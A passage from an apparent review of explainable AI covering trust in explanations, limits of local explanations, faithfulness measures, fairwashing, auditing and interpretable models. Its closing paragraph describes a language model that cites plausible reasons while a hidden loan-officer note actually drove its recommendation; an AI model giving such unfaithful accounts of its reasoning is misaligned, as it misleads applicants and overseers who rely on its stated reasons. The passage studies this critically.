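It can also be unclear whether an organisation intends to mislead. Suppose the invented lender tests two refusal letters and keeps the one that brings fewer complaints. If a soothing letter with no real content brings fewer than an informative one, the lender will end up sending it, though nobody there set out to mislead applicants. Once someone at the lender notices why complaints fell, keeping the letter is no longer an innocent mistake.

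The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. A rule against deception may stop a company from designing a misleading explanation (a later section covers how a provider can hide a model's real reasons), but it won't help a company that misleads people unknowingly. Ehsan and Riedl don't accept good intentions as an excuse. They want designers to study how different people react to an explanation, since a pitfall may appear only in use. They also suggest training for designers and users, and explanations that make people stop and think, for example by asking what would have happened if one input had been different. They haven't tested these remedies, and they don't expect to remove every pitfall.

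### When more trust is deserved

People are sometimes right to trust a model more. Those who underestimated Nourani and colleagues' classifier would have benefited from an explanation that persuaded them to trust it more. A provider with a good model can fairly say that raising trust in it isn't deceptive.

The difficulty is that an empty explanation might have raised their trust just as much if the model had been bad. If a lender with an excellent model sends out empty explanations, its customers' trust will be correct by luck rather than warranted, and will stay as high if the lender later switches to a worse model. To find out which kind of trust an explanation produces, researchers have to vary the quality of the model and the content of the explanation separately. These invented ratings, out of 7, show what they might find:

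| Average trust | Good model | Bad model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Empty explanation | 5 | 5 |
| Informative explanation | 6 | 3 |

The empty explanation raises trust by a point whichever model people use, so the increase doesn't depend on the model's quality. The informative explanation raises trust in the good model and lowers it in the bad one. Researchers who tested only the good model would conclude that both explanations work.

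Few experiments so far cover the whole table. Correll and colleagues tested only a bad model, so they could show that trust rose where it shouldn't have, but not whether the same screen would have raised trust in a fair model even more. Eiband and colleagues' app was a mock-up with no working model behind it, and the court study in an earlier section never varied whether the ruling was right. Some researchers don't measure trust at all. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) compares explanation methods on fake news detectors and concludes that explanations improve the detectors' trustworthiness, but leaves user studies for later. A post-hoc explanation, however, doesn't change how reliable the detector is.

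*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (Papenmeier et al., 2019) varied both the accuracy of the classifier and the faithfulness of its explanations. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and each came with a faithful explanation, a random one or none. Explanations didn't raise people's reported trust in any of the classifiers, and they lowered it for the best one. People distrusted the worst classifier whatever explanation came with it. This is reassuring, but people soon notice when a classifier is wrong 97 times out of 100. The bar exam model was right about most candidates, and people could see its fault only by comparing its predictions across candidates.

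Another approach is to keep the same model and vary whether its answers are right. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers to the same query, one objectively better, and didn't always trust the better one more. In their exam experiment, Palod and colleagues separately counted how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Besides the reasoning trace, they tested an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards, and a version that argued both for and against it.

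| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. The trace made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so on average the trust it added was deserved. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of 25 people who each saw four wrong answers. Only arguments on both sides increased acceptance of right answers while noticeably reducing acceptance of wrong ones, but that 7-point reduction could also be due to chance.

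## How much can one decision's explanation reveal about the model?

A correct explanation of one output may reveal nothing, even to a careful reader, about how the model treats any other case, unless the reader already knows that the model is fairly simple. Günther and colleagues found this for the most common local explanations, using a mathematical framework that they published in 2025 and revised in November 2026.

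Other cases matter because people use an explanation of one output to guess at outputs it doesn't cover. An applicant who learns that missed payments counted against them will expect a better result next time if they miss fewer. A doctor who sees a high attribution for blood pressure may expect the predicted risk to fall if the patient's blood pressure falls.

### Ruling out models

The framework starts with all the models that a person thinks the lender might be using, written $\mathcal{F}$. The lender's actual model, $f$, is one of them. Once the applicant learns the output for their own case, $x_0$, they can rule out every model that would have given a different output. This leaves

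$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

The explanation, $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$, then lets them rule out every model that would have come with a different explanation, which leaves

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

The question is whether this last step narrows down how the model could treat other cases.

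The invented lender gave its refused applicant a score of 20, based on an income of €36,000 and two missed payments. Suppose the explanation gives the slopes of the score at that point, which are 1 point per thousand euros of income and −8 points per missed payment. If the applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum of the two inputs plus a constant, only one rule fits the score and slopes, and the applicant can use it to work out anyone's score. But if the applicant knows only that the score varies smoothly with the inputs, a model that fits the same score and slopes could still give any score to an applicant with different inputs.

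Ruling out a few models isn't enough to make an explanation useful. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it limits the model's possible behaviour on a random sample $S$ of other cases:

$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

This means there must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the models still possible after the explanation can produce fewer combinations of outputs than those possible before it. Slope explanations for decision trees fail this test. A tree's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at its cut-offs, so the slope is nearly always zero. A zero slope rules out trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's income, but a tree with a cut-off one cent away could give everyone in the sample the same output as a tree that was ruled out.

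An explanation can also be faithful but uninformative. "We refused you because your score was 20" is accurate, but it only repeats the output.

### Two models with the same slope

Two models with a single input, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x - 5x^2$, both give 0 at $x = 0$. The slope of $f$ is 1 everywhere, and the slope of $g$ is $1 - 10x$, which is also 1 at $x = 0$. A person whose input is 0 would therefore get the same output and the same slope explanation from either model.

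| $x$ | $f(x)$ | $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

If a score above 0 means approval, someone who takes the slope as advice and raises their input to 0.5 would be approved under $f$ but refused under $g$. Replacing the 5 in $g$ with another number $k$ leaves the output and slope at 0 unchanged. The output at 0.5 becomes $0.5 - k/4$, which can be any number, depending on $k$.

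The general proof covers any finite number of other cases. If a smooth model gives the right output at $x_0$, we can give it the slope that the explanation reports by changing it only in a small region around $x_0$ that contains none of the sampled cases. The changed model fits the explanation and gives the same output as before on every sampled case, so the explanation doesn't rule out any behaviour on the sample.

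Knowing that the model is never very steep doesn't help, because its slope could still change quickly. Even knowing that the model is almost a straight line doesn't help, since tiny ripples can give it any slope at a particular point.

It does help to know, as well, how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of $x$, a model $h$ with output 0 and slope 1 at $x = 0$ must satisfy

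$$|h(x) - x| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}x^2$$

With $\beta = 2$, the output at 0.5 must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. This rules out $g$, whose slope changes by 10 per unit. Without the explanation, someone who knew the slope was never steeper than 3 could say only that the output lay between −1.5 and 1.5.

### Results for each method

Günther and colleagues proved similar results for SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals.

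| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (gradient) | Any differentiable function | There are limits on how steep the model is and how fast its slope changes |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth, or no smaller change would flip the decision |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
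| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth, or the anchor has no exceptions |

An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income identical to the cent. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate each sampled case in a tiny region that contains none of the applicant's exact values, so the sampled cases can have any outputs without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree with three levels can't do this because it has at most eight different outputs.

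SHAP can fail in this way even for a generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each input. Here SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly, minus its average. But if the curves can jump any number of times, knowing the contribution of an income of 36 doesn't help predict the contribution of an income of 37. The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously. If every input falls into one of a few known bands, the model is a table with one output per combination of bands, and SHAP values do narrow down the other outputs.

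A counterfactual reveals the decision for one other case. Even if the lender says that an income of 46 would have been enough, a sufficiently complicated model might still refuse an income of 47. The closest possible counterfactual is more useful, because any smaller change would still have led to a refusal. But software usually searches for a fairly close counterfactual, with no guarantee that it is the closest.

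Revealing the counterfactual's score can also help. Suppose the lender says that an income of 50 thousand euros would score 34, that the pass mark is 30, and that the score never changes by more than 1 point per thousand euros. Then every income from 46 to 54 thousand euros would pass if nothing else changed.

The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as they don't overlap). An auditor with a thousand refusal letters could not be certain of anything about the next application beyond what those decisions already revealed.

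### How strict the definition is

These results are less damning than they sound, because the definition counts only what an explanation makes impossible. Suppose that, according to an anchor, the lender refuses 95% of applicants with two or more missed payments. If the anchor is right, the chance that three such applicants, drawn at random, all get loans is 1 in 8,000. Most people would say they had learned something from the anchor, but it counts as uninformative because that outcome is still possible. Günther and colleagues leave a version of the theory based on high probability to future work.

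An explanation counts as informative if it limits the model's behaviour in even a tiny region. The theorems don't show how much a person could learn from such an explanation, or how. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

The results also depend on what the reader knows. The invented lender's rule is about as simple as a rule can be, but an applicant who doesn't know this can't safely draw conclusions from a counterfactual. Telling the applicant how simple the rule is would fix this, but using a more sophisticated explanation algorithm wouldn't.

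Engineers are in a better position, because they can test a guess about the model by running it on more cases. If an explanation occasionally misleads them, they may lose an afternoon. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging and worry more about high-stakes uses, where people expect to rely on the explanations. Their proofs cover tables of data, such as loan applications, not text or language models.

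### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

The theorems assume that the software calculates the explanation correctly, so somebody has to check that it does. One basic check is whether the explanation would change if the model did. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this check to heat maps for neural networks that classify images.

One test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until no learned weights were left. Another shuffled the labels on the training images before training a network, which then memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

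Randomising the network's weights changed the maps based on plain gradients and those from a popular method called Grad-CAM. But guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps as before. Maps from some other methods could easily mislead a viewer. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, although the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer no longer resembled the original.

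Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks outlines in a picture without using any model. Someone who sees a neatly outlined bird may conclude that the network relied on the bird, when the outline came from the photo. Under the framework above, a map that is the same for every model can't rule out any of them.

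Later work complicated the results for particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation also passed the checks on these tasks. This makes sense because in a photo of a single object, even a random network's map may highlight that object, so the map has little room to change. The paper keeps the principle that a map must depend on the model it explains. It also points out that nobody knows what the correct map would be, so a map can pass these checks and still be wrong.

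A more demanding check is to change the inputs and see how the output moves, as with the deleted words in the first section. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests whether changing the top-ranked input moves the output more than changing the bottom-ranked one by the same amount. The result depends on which changes count as equally large. For the refused applicant, SHAP ranks missed payments (−12) above income (−4). If the lender records income in thousands of euros, one missed payment moves the score by 8 and one unit of income moves it by 1, so the explanation passes. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands, one unit would move the score by 10, and the same explanation would fail.

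### Three measures, three winners

Researchers have proposed many such tests as measures of faithfulness, and the measures can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them:

- Infidelity treats the numbers in an explanation as predictions of how much the model's score would fall if each input changed. It is the average squared error of those predictions, so lower is better.
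- Sufficiency keeps only the inputs that the explanation picks out and removes the rest. If those inputs are enough to support the output, the score should fall very little, so again lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the inputs that the explanation picks out and keeps the rest. If the output depended on them, the score should fall a lot, so higher is better.

One example is a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign a number to every input, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics use the two inputs with the highest numbers.

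| | Numbers for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Explanation B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Explanation C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. A exactly predicts the effect of changing any single input, so its infidelity is zero, but its top two inputs alone produce only 1 of the 20 points. B's top two produce 7 points, the most of the three pairs. Removing C's top two leaves only 1 point, the largest drop. The measures can favor different explanations because the inputs work in combination. Removing input 1 takes away 12 points when the others are present, yet inputs 1 and 2 produce almost nothing without the other two.

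Shanklin and colleagues built this example to prove that such reversals are possible, so it doesn't show how common they are. Some evidence suggests that they happen in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment in which several popular measures agreed only weakly, and the method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

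An auditor who is told about the disagreement still doesn't know which measure to believe. Shanklin and colleagues argue that often none of them is mistaken, because it is unclear exactly what an explanation means. "Missed payments: −12" could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payments, that they were enough to cause it, or that the score would rise by 12 without them. The last reading is false for the invented lender. Without the missed payments the score would rise by 16, but SHAP gives 12 because it compares the applicant with an average person, who has missed 0.5 payments.

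They therefore propose choosing a measure by what the explanation is for. An applicant looking for errors needs to know which facts would make a big difference if they were wrong. SHAP can be a poor guide to this. When the loan rule included a six-point penalty, SHAP split it equally between two inputs, but correcting either one could remove all six points. Shanklin and colleagues raise the same objection to a method that researchers at a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons in credit notices.

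This is a sensible way to choose, but people could still disagree about the choice. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both seem reasonable to require of a refusal letter, so a lender could pick whichever makes its letters look better.

### Explanation cards

If an explanation helps only readers who know something about the model, the provider could supply that knowledge. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose doing this with explanation cards. A card supplements an ordinary explanation with information about how stable it is and what the reader may conclude from it.

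In one example, a 32-year-old has an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and says that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being older or earning more won't hurt her chances. She may also assume that similar people would get the same advice. The bank's statement is a counterfactual explanation, and none of these assumptions follow from it.

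The sample card is for an applicant with no savings, and the model is a decision tree trained on German credit data. The counterfactual advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card says any larger amount would also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that housing and other loans make no difference. It warns that a new job or more dependants could change the result. It also describes which similar applicants would get the same refusal and advice. Hardly anyone would guess the condition about the checking account, and an applicant who opened one to look more respectable might lose the loan.

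The stability information also matters mathematically. If the card gives a region around a counterfactual in which the decision stays the same, the counterfactual is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. A guarantee that more savings are always fine isn't enough by itself, because it applies only if every other input stays exactly the same.

Stability helps with SHAP as well, because the SHAP values and the average output add up to the model's output. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.6, and that each of three SHAP values differs by at most 0.05 among similar patients. Then the predicted risk for all of those patients must lie between 0.45 and 0.75. (These numbers are invented.)

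The sample card for a doctor plots SHAP values for the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient. It also shows how much the prediction would change if each patient's age were different. In one of the paper's cases, the SHAP value for age was higher for older patients, but raising the patient's age lowered the predicted risk. This happened because the SHAP values of the other inputs also depended on age, and the plot for age left them out. On a card, a wide band around the curve means the doctor should not read it as the effect of age.

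Nobody has yet tested whether cards help people, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to later research. Correll and colleagues found that additional correct material on a screen raised trust in a discriminatory model, which is a reason for caution. To make a card for a decision tree, the provider can read the stable region directly from the branches. For a more complicated model, it may have to test a sample of nearby cases and could miss an exception. A card also can't make an unstable explanation stable. If the advice holds only while an applicant's income stays within €200 of its present level, the card can only state that limit.

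### How complicated are real models?

The theorems concern what a reader can safely conclude about a model that might be extremely complicated. A particular trained model may be much better behaved than the worst case. The researchers behind the cards accept that a bank is unlikely to use a very erratic model, but say the applicant can't assume this.

Some of the few trained models in their paper were erratic. A random forest of 20 decision trees predicted whether people in California had a high income. One of its counterfactuals was to work more hours, but working slightly more than that would have lost the favourable prediction again. A single tree with up to ten levels, trained on the same data, behaved much more as people would expect.

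The heart disease models also differed in how stable their SHAP values were. In a forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth, patients with similar records and almost the same age could have SHAP values for age with opposite signs. In a model of 100 trees with only three levels each, most patients around the age of 43 had values between −0.3 and −0.1. However, the misleading plot for age came from this steadier model, so stable SHAP values don't guarantee that a doctor will read them correctly.

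The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they show that ordinary trained models can be unstable but not how often. A lender could easily measure this for its own model by taking the counterfactuals from its last thousand refusals, changing the other details slightly, such as making each applicant a year older, and counting how often an approval turned back into a refusal. If this almost never happened, the worst case would matter little to its customers, as long as the lender told them so.

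## Can a provider pick an explanation that hides the real reason?

A provider can often change the main reason in an explanation without changing the model or writing anything false. The applicant refused by the invented lender had an income of €36,000 and two missed payments. Compared with the average applicant, they got −4 for income and −12 for missed payments. The lender could instead compare the applicant with people who apply for its larger loans. Suppose those people average €60,000 in income and 1.5 missed payments, which gives them an average score of 48.

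| Comparison group | Average score | Income | Missed payments | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 36 | −4 | −12 | −16 |
| Applicants for larger loans | 48 | −24 | −4 | −28 |

Income is now the main reason, though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. Both rows are correct, and the lender could defend either comparison. If the comparison group earns more than the applicant and has missed fewer payments, income ranks first whenever the group's average income (in thousands) plus eight times its average missed payments exceeds 52. A lender with data on many groups may well find some above 52 and some below.

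The choice of explanation affects what the applicant does next. The lender described earlier had listed the same missed payment twice for eleven applicants. An applicant who reads that they were refused because of missed payments may check the dates and find the error. If the explanation cites their income instead, they have little reason to look further, because they already know what they earn.

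*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with made-up data on two groups of people. Comparing a person with everyone, instead of only with that person's own group, moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

### Picking a method

The provider also chooses the explanation method, and different methods often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan denial for which one explanation showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against.

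Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because the methods measure different things. For example, LIME and SHAP give different numbers for the loan rule, and neither is wrong. Nearly all the data scientists knew that such numbers aren't comparable. They worried when methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how the inputs ranked, or whether an input raised or lowered the output.

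Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed even more about which words mattered in news articles. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions of a photo mattered, so how much freedom a provider has to choose an explanation depends on the kind of data.

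In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suited tables of data (23%). Fourteen of them had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of the 14 settled them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. (The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.)

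Nobody in the survey was trying to deceive anyone, but people who choose the explanation that matches their intuition are choosing the most plausible one, which may not be the most faithful. One participant noticed that a method rated only age and race as important, and thought the data might be biased. A lender who saw that result would have an obvious motive to switch methods, and could give any of the usual reasons for switching.

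*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. Providers would then have fewer conflicting explanations to choose from. This wouldn't guarantee faithful explanations, since methods can agree and still be wrong about the model.

### Picking a counterfactual

The lender can also choose which counterfactual to put in its letter. If it wants this customer back, it can suggest an income of €38,000 with one missed payment. The customer would then need a raise of only €2,000 once an old missed payment drops off the record. If the lender doesn't want the customer back, it can suggest an income of €46,000 instead.

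Real models give a provider many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual in a standard set of German credit records with 20 facts about each person. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes how a bank could use this choice to hide discrimination. Suppose a bank favours one demographic group, and a refused applicant would have got the loan either by belonging to that group or by earning twice as much. If the bank mentions only the income, its explanation is true but gives the applicant no hint that they could contest the decision. The paper also lists less sinister motives, such as avoiding blame.

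### When the two sides want different things

Bordt and colleagues don't object to explanations in what they call cooperative contexts, where everyone has the same goal. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, and so does a company that develops a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. The context is adversarial when a bank refuses a loan and the customer suspects discrimination. The bank knows the customer may use the explanation against it, so it has no incentive to reveal much.

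Some researchers argue that post-hoc explanations can't do their job when a bank explains why it refused an applicant. The bank controls the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and often the comparison data. A complicated model also has no single true reason for its decision that anyone could check the explanation against. The bank can therefore pick an explanation that suits it, and the applicant will struggle to show that it is wrong. People who mislead each other usually risk losing trust later, but a refused applicant may receive one letter and never deal with the bank again.

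Even the choice of model gives the bank some freedom over the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model on a set of diabetes records. The models were about equally accurate and agreed on 94% of cases, but even when they made the same prediction for a patient, their SHAP values could differ. A bank could train both types and keep the one whose explanations look better, and an examiner would find it hard to object to either model.

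The argument is strongest when the bank can see the explanations before it chooses. A regulator could prevent some of this selection by fixing the method, settings and comparison group in advance. The rule needn't be the best possible one to stop a bank from picking the explanation that suits it. This matters because no choice is obviously right, and *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) concludes that none of the many methods is clearly better than the rest. The bank would still be free to choose its model, which is much harder to standardise.

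The two sides' interests are rarely completely opposed. A lender loses money when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has some reason to welcome a correction. It has much less reason to help an applicant discover discrimination, which could lead to a lawsuit.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that this is possible with a model that used American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people whose predictions they wanted to explain, the shares of men and women with a favourable prediction differed by 13 percentage points. They then produced a short list of if-then rules as an explanation, which matched the model's predictions for 91% of these people but had a gap of only 6 points. A tool that ranks inputs by influence placed sex second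 for the model and last for the rules.

An explanation that matches the model in 91% of cases can easily hide a gap between men and women. Suppose a model gives a favourable prediction to 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 points. An explanation that wrongly shows a favourable prediction for 70 more women reduces the apparent gap to 6 points and still matches the model in 96.5% of cases.

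Explanations of single predictions left even more room to hide the real reason. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction, for whom the model treated men and women with similar records differently. For each woman, they found rules that gave the correct prediction for her and showed no gap between men and women. The method worked less well on data about reoffending, where the rules halved the gap between racial groups but matched the model only 75% of the time.

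The rules also matched the model slightly less well for people outside the group they were made for, which might have helped an auditor spot them. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) later found that such explanations can carry over to new people and even to other models, so they are likely to be hard to detect. The paper suggests measuring the risk by finding how much the gap varies among all the explanations that match a model well. If it varies widely, a small gap in the company's chosen explanation is weak evidence about the model.

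Other researchers have built discriminatory models whose standard explanations looked harmless. This evidence comes from experiments on public datasets, so it shows that a dishonest company could do this, but not whether any company does. Real cases would be hard to spot, because a successful misleading explanation would look like an ordinary one.

An explanation can also make a model appear to use a factor that it may not use, as a dispute over COMPAS shows. American courts use this commercial tool in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.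 Because the formula is secret, nobody outside the company could check it to settle the dispute.

### What outsiders can check

Applicants could try to catch a dishonest lender by comparing their letters. Suppose the lender claims that it refuses everyone with two or more missed payments and an income under €46,000. If anyone who fits that description got a loan, the claim is false. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied how many decisions and explanations an auditor or a group of users would need for this kind of check.

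Researchers have proved that the number of decisions needed to test an explanation grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people it covers. If an explanation covers one applicant in 1,000, a collection of 10,000 decisions will include about ten people to test it on. If it covers one in a million, the collection will usually include nobody except the person who received it.

Explanations of models with many inputs tend to cover very few cases. For one artificial dataset, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for some cases, any explanation of a common type must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is about one case in 1.2 billion.

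According to the paper, outsiders could still check anchors for data with few inputs, because the anchor method looks for rules that cover many cases. The paper's analysis doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP value doesn't come with a description of the other people it applies to. An applicant who reads "missed payments: −12" can't use this check.

Even a successful check would catch only false explanations. The lender's two sets of SHAP values are both correct, and so are all its counterfactuals, so no amount of comparing letters with decisions would expose a lender that picks the most convenient one. (An earlier section covered a separate problem, that a correct explanation may reveal nothing certain about other cases.)

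### What an auditor would need instead

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs access to the model itself. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an auditor who can run the model on cases they choose should ignore the provider's explanations. To find out whether a lender treats men and women differently, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex, or run the model on a large set of realistic applications and compare the approval rates. The auditor designs these tests, although they may resemble explanation methods.

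An auditor can do part of this without the model. If the lender has recorded every decision and knows the sex of its applicants, the auditor can compare approval rates and might find, for example, that the lender approves 30% of men and 17% of women. This doesn't prove discrimination, because the men and women may differ in ways that matter for repayment, but the lender can't hide the gap by rewording its letters. Approval rates can't be used to check whether the lender recorded one applicant's payments correctly. For that, the applicant needs to see their own data.

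Access to the code and training data would let an auditor discover whether someone had tampered with the explanation software. It wouldn't show that the lender had chosen the wrong comparison group, since several groups would be reasonable. Records of how the lender made its choices could help. If they show that it switched from all applicants to applicants for larger loans a week after complaints about missed payments, the auditor can ask why.

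Bordt and colleagues warn that an examiner may lack the staff to study a system that a large team built, even with access to every file. Companies are also likely to resist sharing a valuable model (a later section covers trade secrets).

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models, which need no separate explanation, instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched a black box completely, people could use the explanation and throw the black box away. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a person who can't tell where has no good reason to trust the explanation or the model.

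Rudin also denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate. On tables of meaningful facts, such as loan or court records, simple models are often about as accurate. COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about a person, was no more accurate on data from one Florida county than a model with three if-then rules based on age, sex and number of past offences. Using more facts also leads to more typing errors. If staff make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

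Rudin argues that companies keep selling black-box tools because they can charge for a secret model but not for three short rules, and face no consequences if a typing error keeps someone in prison. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be, so that others could judge whether the black box is worth using.

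A simple model isn't enough, though. The invented lender's rule is as interpretable as a rule can be, and the lender could still choose between −12 for missed payments and −24 for income. It has that choice only because the applicant sees the letter and not the rule. Once the lender publishes the rule, anyone can work out every attribution and counterfactual. Rudin makes a related point about COMPAS, which, according to its documentation, would be interpretable if the company didn't keep it secret. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this with a provider and recipient who want different things.

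### Accuracy, cost and proxies

The evidence on accuracy mostly supports Rudin. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 tasks from drug research, in which interpretable models were only slightly less accurate than black boxes. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off. However, *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. Its developers also designed it to be interpretable, but a loan officer would probably find it much harder to follow than a points score.

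A small loss of accuracy can still matter. A lender that decides 100,000 applications a year would make 1,000 more mistakes with a model that is one percentage point less accurate. Rudin answers that people can improve a model they understand. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

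In some uses, there may be no simple model to switch to. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) agrees with much of Rudin's criticism but points out that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes having a language model read the documents in a case while a separate, published probability model makes the decision. Reliably turning free text into that model's inputs is still an open problem. A lender, however, could avoid that problem by asking for the applicant's income on a form.

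Rudin accepts that good interpretable models take more work to build, and that many organisations lack people with the right training. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very simple models took significantly longer to train. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, so a lender would have to try several. The study didn't include black boxes, so its results don't settle whether interpretable models are as accurate. Rudin thinks the extra work is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do. But the lender pays for that work, while much of the harm falls on applicants. This is a reason to require interpretable models by law instead of waiting for lenders to choose them.

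An interpretable model can also discriminate through proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a characteristic such as race or sex. The invented lender's rule uses only income and missed payments. Suppose nobody has missed a payment, and 80% of male applicants but only 60% of female applicants earn at least €30,000. The rule approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women. An applicant who reads the rule can confirm that it doesn't use sex, and might wrongly conclude that men and women are approved at the same rate.

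Rudin replies that people can detect and debate such problems more easily when they can see the model. That is true of this rule, since anyone can ask whether women earn less and whether the pass mark needs to be so high. But the answers aren't in the rule, so an auditor would still have to compare approval rates even if the lender published it.

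## Do language models' stated reasons match why they answered?

Language models' stated reasons often don't match why they answered, or match only partly. A model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. Suppose the invented lender uses a language model to read each application and recommend a decision. A loan officer has added a note saying "I'd refuse this one", and the model recommends refusal, citing the two missed payments. The applicant did miss them, so the reason is plausible. But if the model would have recommended approval without the note, then the note caused the recommendation to refuse, and the applicant will never learn about it.

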